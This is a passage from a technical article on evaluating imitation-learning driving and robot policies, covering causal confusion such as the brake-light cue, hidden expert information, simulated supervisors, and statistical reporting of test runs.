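Forty participants rated B's speeds higher and three preferred A's. These are large differences, but everyone drove with A first, so practice may account for some of them. A control group that used A for all six drives would have shown how much. The counting rules also favoured B for target speeds. If a driver raised the target by 5 km/h, System A didn't save the change, so the driver had to make it again on the next drive, and this counted as another intervention. System B carried the change over, and the researchers counted only new changes. The pedal figures, which don't have this problem,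 fell by nearly half.

Overall satisfaction also depended on things other than how the car drove. Six participants rated B lower than A overall. Several of them preferred B's speeds but still rated A higher, mainly because B didn't explain what it was doing. B could drive faster or slower than the displayed speed, which some found confusing. Others were annoyed that B had learned from a pedal press they hadn't intended.

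The study doesn't establish whether participants were more satisfied when the car drove more like them. They generally described B as more natural and human-like, but Schwager and colleagues didn't compare its speeds with the same people's manual driving. The researchers had a good reason to aim for satisfaction rather than similarity. Of four earlier studies they cite, two found that drivers prefer an automated style like their own, and two found that drivers want the car to be more cautious than they are. If the second pair is right, drivers would rate a perfect copy of their own driving lower than a more cautious version of it.

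High ratings are therefore evidence that a policy meets a person's standards as a passenger, which may differ from how that person drives. Researchers would need to record each participant driving the same road manually, then check whether the participants whose adapted systems came closest to their own speeds were also the most satisfied.

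## Checking what the policy's actions depend on

A policy can satisfy its passengers, avoid takeovers and match the expert's runs while responding to something the expert ignores. These measures are all based on what the policy does, and a policy that relies on a different cue from the expert can still take the same actions as long as the two cues appear together.

### Braking because the brake light is on

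*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for a while, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well, and the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts to brake. A policy that learns from the same images with the dashboard covered has to use the view of the road to decide when to brake.

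Very little of this appears in an open-loop score. In an invented example, the driver meets ten hazards in 1,000 recorded steps and brakes for the ten steps that each hazard lasts. The light in each image reflects the previous action, so it turns on and off one step late.

| | Hazard, light on | Hazard, light off | No hazard, light on | No hazard, light off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the log | 90 | 10 | 10 | 890 |
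| Driver | brakes | brakes | doesn't brake | doesn't brake |
| Policy that follows the light | brakes | doesn't brake | brakes | doesn't brake |

The policy agrees with the driver on 98% of steps. A policy that recognised hazards would agree with the driver on every step, but a lamp is much easier to recognise than a hazard, so training may well produce a policy that relies on the lamp.

To see whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in five simulated tasks. They added it as an extra number in two control tasks, getting a weak car up a hill and making a one-legged figure hop, and as a small symbol on the screen in three Atari games. Policies with and without the previous action had nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. In the control tasks, the policies with it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those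 without it, or failed completely. In Pong, they had lower held-out error but scored lower in the game.

They also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A policy that received the car's recent path had a better validation score than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989, lower is better). When driving, it had more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and nearly twice as many collisions, though both measures varied a lot.

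### Searching for the expert's cues

Statistical tests on the demonstrations may not identify the inputs that cause the expert's actions. In the hill-climbing task, once the tests took the past into account, the previous action seemed slightly more informative about the expert's next action than the two inputs that caused it.

De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network with a random subset of its inputs hidden each time. With n inputs, this gives 2^n policies, each relying on a different subset. They then tried two ways to choose among them:

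- **Expert queries:** The program finds situations in which the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. It favours the subsets whose policies give the expert's answers.
- **Trial runs:** The policies perform the task, and the program favours the subsets that earn the most reward.

In both control tasks, trial runs and expert queries each found the true causes. Trial runs needed only tens of attempts. Expert queries needed far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds for the hill-climbing task and tens of thousands for the hopping task. In the Atari games, only trial runs helped. This is a problem for faithfulness because trial runs select the inputs that lead to the most reward, which may not be the inputs the expert relies on.

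The search also assumes that each input has a single meaning. When the researchers scrambled the hill task's inputs together, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Camera images also mix several meanings in each input. *Causal-ACT*, the robot policy in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), doesn't need separated inputs, but it encodes an image as 153,600 numbers, which is too many to try every subset.

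### What later work confirmed and limited

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) found the same problem in several environments and called it the copycat problem, because the policy repeats its previous action. Leaving past actions out of the input may not be enough, because policies commonly infer those actions from a series of observations, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021).

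*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal explanation. It attributes the failures to the learner's errors affecting its later inputs, and proposes measuring and correcting the resulting shift in those inputs. But it accepts that hidden causes would do harm even with unlimited data.

Newer robot policies can have the opposite fault. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, trained a small network to predict each action from the one before and computed

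error in predicting the expert's actions / error in predicting the policy's actions

A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions depend on past actions more than the expert's do. Older policies that output a single action scored above 1. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise, depended on past actions 10 to 100 times less than the expert did.

More information about the past can still hurt these policies. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot's image encoder to track how many buttons the robot had pressed while entering a password. The encoder became more accurate on expert runs, but its accuracy on the policy's own runs fell from 86% to 18%, and the policy's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They blame a lack of variety in the recorded histories.

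Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about long histories. For *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, they trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories often work well with a suitable network and enough data. They add that nobody has rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies. Causal confusion is best treated as a risk to check for, and *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists it as one.

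A policy can also rely on the wrong cue in the background. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background. When tested against that background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and it succeeded 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

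### What the expert sees and the learner can't

Sometimes the learner's input doesn't contain the right cue. Suppose a car passes a parked van 100 times, and on 20 of those passes a pedestrian behind the van is about to step out. The driver, who sits high enough to see the pedestrian, brakes on those 20 passes and continues on the other 80. The learner's camera is lower, and its image is the same on all 100 passes.

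A policy that receives only this image can do no better than brake with some fixed probability q. The share of passes on which it differs from the driver is

0.2 · (1 − q) + 0.8 · q = 0.2 + 0.6 · q

The policy differs from the driver least often, on 20% of passes, when q is 0 and it never brakes. At q = 0.2 it brakes as often as the driver, but on average for only 4 of the 20 pedestrians, and it differs on 32% of passes. At q = 1 it brakes for every pedestrian and differs on 80% of passes. Recording more passes would not bring the difference to zero for any value of q.

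Real driving data have such gaps. Ruan and Di (2022), in *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning*, note that two widely used highway datasets don't properly record tail lights and turn signals, which drivers react to. They construct a case where the expert earns the full reward of 1 and a learner that copies the expert's recorded choices earns 0.5. In a related case, the learner can match the expert if it also receives the previous state and action. The previous action helps here, although it caused the problem in the Atari games, so always hiding it from the learner would be too simple a rule.

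Giving some situations more weight doesn't supply the missing information either. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that such methods change where the learner trains but not how its inputs relate to the expert's actions. A policy with memory could do better if the camera had recorded the pedestrian walking behind the van.

### LEAD: an expert the learner can follow

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, changed the expert instead. They worked in the CARLA driving simulator, where the expert is often a program that knows the exact position and speed of every road user. The learner has to rely on sensors such as cameras. They restricted the program in several ways:

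- It ignores moving road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, and allows for weather and darkness.
- It keeps to the speed of nearby traffic where that is below the limit, because the learner isn't told the limit.
- It brakes for visible hazards nearby instead of relying on exact speeds.
- It slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars at junctions.

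They then trained the same learner on the same amount of data from each expert. The driving score, out of 100, combines route progress with penalties for infractions.

| | Original expert | Restricted expert |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's score, routes of about 2 km | 22.51 | 34.05 |
| Learner's score, routes of about 150 m | 83.56 | 84.94 |
| Expert's own score, 2 km routes | 73 | 73 |
| Expert's own score, 150 m routes | 97.0 | 96.8 |

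The two experts drove about equally well, so the learner's gain came from having an expert it could imitate. The gain was large only on the long routes.

The expert also knew its detailed route, while the learner had only a single point to aim for and sometimes steered toward it through obstacles. Nguyen and colleagues changed how the network used this point and then supplied three points instead of one. The scores rose to 42.13 and 89.29, but the car strayed from its route more often because it had been using the point to find its way back.

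These scores measure how well the learner drives, and its target has changed from an expert who sees everything to a more cautious one. Changing the target is reasonable if the engineers report it. However, engineers can't make a human driver ignore a pedestrian, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrations.

### Mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

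Hidden information causes another problem for a policy that receives its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it.

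Over repeated choices, this mistake can reinforce itself. In another of their examples, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the choice as the expert's, that choice is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times as likely if machine 3 is the best. The loss is only 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 as likely. Together,

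6 · 1/3 = 2

so a loss doubles the odds of machine 3 against any other machine. The correct calculation leaves out the 6 and cuts the odds to a third. In three sample runs, a model that made the mistake settled on a wrong machine twice. A model that didn't make it ended up mostly on the best machine in all three.

The solution is to treat the model's own action as a causal intervention, which is set from outside and so carries no evidence about the hidden fact. In training, the learner acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact gives the action they would have taken. DAgger collects the same kind of labels for a different reason. Ortega and colleagues argue that hidden facts make these labels necessary, because without them the bias remains however much data there is. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough without assumptions about what was hidden.

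A takeover is a different kind of intervention, and it only partly solves the problem. Ortega and colleagues don't discuss takeovers, but we can extend their example. Suppose the supervisor steps in only when the learner reaches for the frog. Every correction recorded after a reach for box 1 is then towards box 2. A policy trained only on corrections, as in HG-DAgger, would learn to switch boxes every time. If the engineers also train it on the reaches that the supervisor allowed, it would learn to switch only half the time, provided the supervisor notices every wrong reach. The policy's input should also mark who performed each past action, because only the expert's actions are evidence of what the expert knew.

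The fix removes the policy's false confidence but gives it no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible when the observations reveal the hidden fact.

### Four tests

**The engineers change one input at a time.** For example, they take a recorded moment, switch on the brake light in the image, and show the original and edited versions to the policy and the expert. If only one of them reacts to the change, that counts against the policy's faithfulness. Recordings of where the expert looked, which *GABRIL* (2025) uses in training, can suggest which inputs to change.

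It also matters whether the action changes in the right way. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested a robot that had to return a block to its original tray. They built 64 pairs of histories that ended in the same present state, with both trays empty, so the robot could identify the right tray only from memory. Swapping the memory changed the action in every pair, but the robot chose correctly only 73% of the time. It was right for both histories in all three repeats for only 20 of the pairs. The same policy had passed all 20 ordinary trials of this task. At one step of another task, the swap changed the action in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot chose.

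As a control, Zhang and colleagues varied a detour that shouldn't matter, and the rate of correct choices barely changed. They took the correct answers from the rules of the task. A human expert would have to give the answers without being in control, which students in the study by Laskey and colleagues found difficult. The test also doesn't measure how often the situations it covers arise. If the policy can get the same information from two places, changing one may have no effect even though the policy uses it.

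**Removing the suspected cue.** Engineers can cover the dashboard in a trained policy's images, or retrain the policy without it. A policy that stops braking when the lamp is covered is unfaithful, because the driver would still brake. If retraining improves the policy, as it did in the driving game, that also suggests the original relied on a wrong cue. However, a trained policy may fail only because the covered image differs from its training images. A retrained policy may recover the cue from other inputs, or lose information that the expert does use.

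Another test starts both the policy and the expert from states off the expert's usual path. The car might start at speed with a pedestrian already ahead, or near the edge of the lane. According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a copycat policy keeps going and brakes late or not at all. That counts against the policy whatever the cause, but the test can't show whether the policy relied on a wrong cue or simply lacked practice. Scoring the parts of the task separately helps. In tasks where a robot had to return a block to its starting place, Agarwal and colleagues found that policies with long histories mostly failed at moving the block. When they did move it, they usually remembered where it belonged.

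One test is to have the driver see only the learner's camera images, either in a simulator or at a safe speed on a closed track. Suppose a driver who previously braked for 20 pedestrians in 100 passes now slows down at every parked van. The learner's inputs then don't support the original behaviour, so the policy can't be reproducing it. If the policy also differs from the restricted driver, missing information doesn't fully explain its difference from the driver's original behaviour. The test doesn't identify which information matters, and a driver who knows the road may remember what the camera doesn't show. Driving from a screen can also make people clumsier, so the engineers should compare the results with those from a screen that shows the full view.

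### When takeovers expose a wrong cue

Supervision can reveal the brake-light policy quickly. A hazard appears while the light is off, the car doesn't brake, and the driver takes over. But training on these takeovers may do little to correct the policy. In a ten-step takeover, the driver brakes with the light off on the first step and with it on for the other nine, because the driver is already braking. Ten such takeovers add 10 steps that contradict the wrong cue and 90 that agree with it, the same proportion as in the original log.

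With DAgger, the policy stays in control and never brakes, so the light stays off and all 100 labels pair braking with the light off. Collecting these labels requires letting the car continue towards a hazard, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real car. If the data comes from takeovers, engineers can give the first step of each takeover extra weight or cover the light in training.

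The brake light is a convenient case because the learner's own driving separates it from the hazard, whereas a background colour doesn't depend on what the robot does. If the background were white behind every book without another on top, and only behind those books, a policy that followed the colour would never make a mistake in training. The supervisor would have no reason to step in, and rebalancing the data wouldn't help, because the log would contain no exceptions to give more weight. As with inferring a goal from behaviour, more data of the same kind couldn't show whether the policy depends on the colour or on whether there is another book on top.

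Having only rare exceptions is almost as bad as having none. If the cue and the right reason do not coincide in one run out of 1,000 on average, there is only a 39% chance that 500 supervised runs will include such a case, and it would take about 3,000 runs to raise the chance to 95%. Deliberately placing a book with another on top in front of a white background takes much less effort.

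## Running and reporting an evaluation

Published studies of learning from interventions seldom include tests like these. Three studies by a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, illustrate what researchers measure instead. All three use the MetaDrive driving simulator and test the finished policies on roads not used in training.

### What three studies measured

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023), five students supervised every run that needed a person. Cai and colleagues used a trained neural network instead of a person to test the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, their system for deciding when to ask for help.

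Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, used both people and neural networks as supervisors. Their method shows the supervisor where the car will be over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action. If the supervisor takes over, the method assumes they would prefer the same correction at the next few predicted positions too, and the policy learns from these assumed preferences.

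| | Proxy Value Propagation | Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | Predictive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | driving, moving between rooms | driving, moving between rooms | driving, wiping a table, placing a ring on a peg |
| Expert | five students | trained network | five students for driving, trained networks for all tasks |
| Training runs per method | five without people, fewer with people | five | five |
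| Test runs per policy | several | 50 | 50 |
| Safety measures | crashes | crashes | crashes |
| Success measures | arrivals, distance covered, reward | arrivals, distance covered, reward | arrivals, distance covered, reward |
| Effort measures | steps under human control, stress rating | steps that needed the expert | steps under human control |
| Comparison with the expert | rating of how well the policy followed the person's intentions | share of critical moments when the actions differed | only the expert's own scores |
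| Success in MetaDrive (expert's own) | 85.7% (97%) | 82% (84%) | 76% (95%) with people, 80% (83%) with a network |

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, the method produces a policy that "faithfully emulates human behaviors". Success and crash rates can't support that claim, because it is hard to tell from them whether a policy learned from people. In the same tests, a standard reinforcement-learning policy trained on the simulator's reward, without human data, succeeded on 82% of drives and had 0.73 crashes per drive. The policy that learned from people had 0.90 crashes per drive, and the human drivers had 0.39.

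The questionnaire comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Participants gave Proxy Value Propagation 4.8 out of 5 for complying with their intentions, compared with 3.0 for HG-DAgger. But the form's example of a good score was an agent that drives like the participant, so that the participant doesn't need to take over, which mixes resemblance with a low intervention rate. The five raters had also trained the policies themselves.

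The 2023 paper also proves a result about following the person's intentions, but it applies to training, when the person can still take over. Let m be the share of all steps on which the learner does something undesired and nobody intervenes, e the share of the person's own actions that are undesired, and i the intervention rate. The car does something undesired on at most m + e · i of all steps. If m is 0.01, e is 0.02 and i is 0.37, that is 1.7%. But if every intervention prevented an undesired action, the learner alone would have chosen an undesired action on 38% of all steps.

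Cai and colleagues compared the learner's actions directly with the expert network's. They counted how often the two differed by more than a threshold at moments when the network would brake or turn hard. They set the threshold to the average gap between learner and expert on the expert's recorded steps, so it reflects how far off the learner was rather than how large a difference would matter.

Similar success rates are limited evidence that a learner is faithful to the expert, because the two may fail on different roads. If the learner succeeds on 82% of roads and the expert on 84%, their results could differ on up to 34% of roads. Researchers who test both on the same roads can report how often the two had the same result without running extra tests.

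In the driving tests of Predictive Preference Learning, participants were told to put safe driving first and then guide the car towards their personal preferences. The reported measures cover safety and success, but none tests whether the car learned those preferences.

### What a simulated supervisor can show

Simulating the supervisor lets researchers know its objective exactly, ask it for an action in any state, and repeat the experiment as often as they like. They can also change one thing at a time, such as how late it intervenes. If a method can't reproduce the behavior of a consistent program that acts on the same inputs as the learner, it probably won't reproduce a person's behavior either.

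Success with a program is much weaker evidence about people. Cai and colleagues ran the same driving methods with both kinds of supervisor:

| Method | Share of steps under expert control: people | Network | Learner's success: people | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 29% | 20% | 76% | 80% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 49% | 25% | 46% | 56% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 52% | 27% | 23% | 33% |
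| HACO, an earlier method from the group | 63% | 26% | 11% | 36% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 69% | 39% | 1% | 11% |

People drove better than the network, with a success rate of 95% against 83%, but every method learned less successfully from people. With the four older methods, people were in control for roughly twice as much of the training. One likely reason is that the network took over only when the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow, whereas people could intervene whenever the car did something they wouldn't have done. The network also presumably acted on the same 259 numbers as the learner, while people watched the road on a screen.

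The choice of simulated supervisor can also change which method looks best. In the tests by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the rule based on single actions favoured HG-DAgger, while random takeovers favoured a different method. Their progress-based model produced the same ranking as real users, but its success rates may still differ from those obtained with real users.

The tests of the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism are partly circular. At the start of training, the network standing in for the human expert took over whenever its action differed from the learner's by more than a threshold, and the system learned when to request help by training on examples labelled with the same rule. Its success at learning that rule is little evidence that it would learn when a person would intervene. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments with people.

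Engineers can make a simulated supervisor more relevant by fitting it to one person's recorded driving. If they use total variation and the same features throughout, then

distance(policy, person) ≤ distance(policy, program) + distance(program, person)

If the policy is 0.05 from the program and the program is 0.20 from the person, the policy is between 0.15 and 0.25 from the person. Further training against the program can't be relied on to bring that distance below 0.20, so the engineers also have to measure how closely the program resembles the person. Without that measurement, they can claim only that the policy is faithful to the program.

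### Preparing the test

An evaluation should start with a claim that fills in all four parts of the definition. For the parked vehicle, the claim might be "On approaches like those in the log, the policy passes on the left as often as driver 1 does, to within five percentage points." The expert is driver 1, the target is the driver's pattern in choosing a side, the situations are approaches like those in the log, and the tolerance is five percentage points. Before they see any results, the engineers should write down the claim, the features they will compare, and what counts as a success.

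Next, they collect uninterrupted runs by the expert. The controls have to be the same as in training, because they affect how people act. In the 2023 study, people with a gamepad tended to push the stick to its limits, while the keyboard changed steering and speed in small steps. The same person could therefore appear to have a different driving style with each device.

The engineers should set aside whole roads or objects for the final test and use others to choose among saved versions of the policy. Both the 2023 study and the tests of the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism report the best version from each training run. If the engineers choose the best version using the same test runs they report, the result will be too high. Suppose ten versions each succeed 80% of the time. Over 50 runs each, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest score will average about 88%.

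The number of situations can matter more than the number of runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, recommends counting objects instead of attempts when a claim is about unseen objects. Similarly, 100 drives on five new roads are good evidence about those roads but weak evidence about new roads in general.

### Running the measures

The engineers can begin with the open-loop measures and then let each policy run alone from the same starting conditions as the expert. They should run the policies in random order, so that a change in lighting or a worn tyre doesn't affect only one of them. If a safety driver has to take over, they should count the run as ended at that point.

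Measuring the supervisor requires a separate session with planted errors and a few unannounced runs by the expert. The input tests, such as covering the brake light, come next, even if the policy has passed every other test.

If several people trained policies, the engineers should report a result for each person. They can also measure the distance from each policy to every person's own runs:

| | Driver 1's runs | Driver 2's runs | Driver 3's runs |
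|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained by driver 1 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Policy trained by driver 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Policy trained by driver 3 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

In this invented example, the policies trained by drivers 1 and 2 are each clearly closest to their own driver. Driver 3's policy is about as close to driver 2 as to driver 3, so it may have learned only how people generally drive. Averaging the three diagonal distances would have hidden this. Neither of the two UCLA studies with human supervisors reports results for individual supervisors.

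The report should give counts as well as percentages. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) also recommends defining success precisely and stating when each policy was tested and how the starting conditions relate to those in training. A claim of faithfulness requires the same details for the expert's runs.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a policy completes 50 independent runs without a takeover. If the true chance of a takeover in a run is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^50. Setting this to 0.05 gives

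p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

At 95% confidence, the true takeover rate could therefore be as high as about 5.8% per run. It takes about 300 runs without a takeover to rule out a rate above 1%.

When a policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, a success rate measured over a few runs is very uncertain. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tests, gives a margin of about 30 percentage points either way for ten runs at a success rate near 50%, and about 10 points for 100 runs. Near 90%, the simple formula gives a margin of 19 points for ten runs, which extends past 100%. A Bayesian interval always stays within 100%. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) treats every success rate as equally likely before testing, so s successes in n runs give the distribution Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) for the success rate. For nine successes in ten runs, the central 95% of that distribution runs from 59% to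 98%.

The unit in these calculations is the run, because steps within a run aren't independent. A car that has drifted to the kerb at one step will probably still be near it at the next. Suppose a policy does 100 runs of 200 steps, and in ten of them the car spends half the steps too close to the kerb. That is 1,000 of 20,000 steps, or 5%. The 95% interval is 4.7% to 5.3% if we treat the steps as independent, but about 2% to 8% if we treat each run as one observation. The first interval is too narrow, because all 1,000 of those steps come from just ten runs.

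Another way to get an interval is to draw whole runs at random from the results, with replacement, and recalculate the rate, repeating this many times. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) does this 10,000 times. The method also works for complicated measures such as total variation, although that measure's upward bias in small samples has to be dealt with separately. But the method fails when nothing went wrong in any run. For example, every redraw from 50 runs without a takeover gives a rate of zero, so the interval has no width.

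Repeating the test runs also doesn't show what would happen if the engineers trained the policy again, or if someone else supervised it. Let E be the number of experts, S the number of times the engineers train a policy with each expert, and n the number of test runs per policy. The variance of the average success rate is

σ²_expert / E + σ²_training / (E · S) + σ²_run / (E · S · n)

where each σ is the standard deviation from that source. Suppose the values are 0.10 for experts, 0.05 for training and 0.40 for single runs, which corresponds to a success rate of 80%. With one expert, five trainings and 50 test runs per policy, the standard error is 0.106. Doubling the number of test runs only lowers it to 0.104. Five experts with one training each lower it to 0.056, with no more testing than in the original plan.

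That calculation is for a claim about experts in general. For a claim about one named driver, the first term disappears and the error for the original plan is 0.034, but the result applies only to that driver. Most claims of faithfulness are of this narrower kind.

The reported spread between training runs includes chance differences from the test. The success rates of the five policies trained with the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism had a standard deviation of 0.06. With 50 test runs per policy and a success rate of 82%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.054, so the policies may have been almost equally good.

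To claim that a policy matches the driver within a tolerance of five points, the engineers have to show that a larger gap is implausible. Finding no significant difference is not enough. With 100 passes each by learner D and the driver, the margin of error on the difference in how often they go left is about 13 points either way. Even if both went left exactly 70 times, a gap of ten points would still be plausible. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 650 passes each. If that is too many, the engineers should state a wider tolerance before the test.

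### The four learners side by side

The next table collects the main results from the earlier parked-vehicle calculations. These are expected values, so they have no sampling error. The two rows that mention a cyclist assume that the driver went right exactly when a cyclist was on the left.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, lower is better | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
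| Identical choices in the log | 0% | 0% | 70% | 58% |
| Mean log-likelihood, higher is better | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −0.61 |
| Runs that get past the vehicle | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Total variation, side taken | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total variation, side and cyclist | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Takeovers per 100 runs, collisions only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeovers per 100 runs, collisions or no progress | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
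| Takeovers per 100 runs, also the wrong side for the cyclist | 100 | 100 | 30 | 42 |

The results for Learner D support the claim that it reproduces the driver's pattern in choosing a side, but not that it chooses for the driver's reasons.

An evaluator can claim that C reaches the goal by one of the driver's routes, as long as the goal doesn't include keeping clear of the cyclist.

The results for B support only the claim that it avoids collisions, as with the simulated spacecraft of Pronovost and colleagues that never landed. A has the lowest squared error of the four but hits the vehicle every time.

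Each of these failures, and two from earlier sections, can go unnoticed with one measure and be plain with another:

| Failure | Measure that misses it | Measure that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging two good actions into a bad one (A) | mean squared error | a single closed-loop run |
| Avoiding trouble without doing the task (B) | takeovers for collisions only | share of runs that finish the task |
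| Using only one of the expert's routes (C) | success rate | distribution of routes over many runs |
| Matching the expert's proportions without the expert's reasons (D) | total variation on the side taken | the same comparison with the cyclist recorded |
| Braking because the brake light is on | agreement on recorded steps | starting at speed with a hazard ahead and the light off |
| A supervisor who has become more lenient | falling intervention rate | unannounced runs by an old policy |
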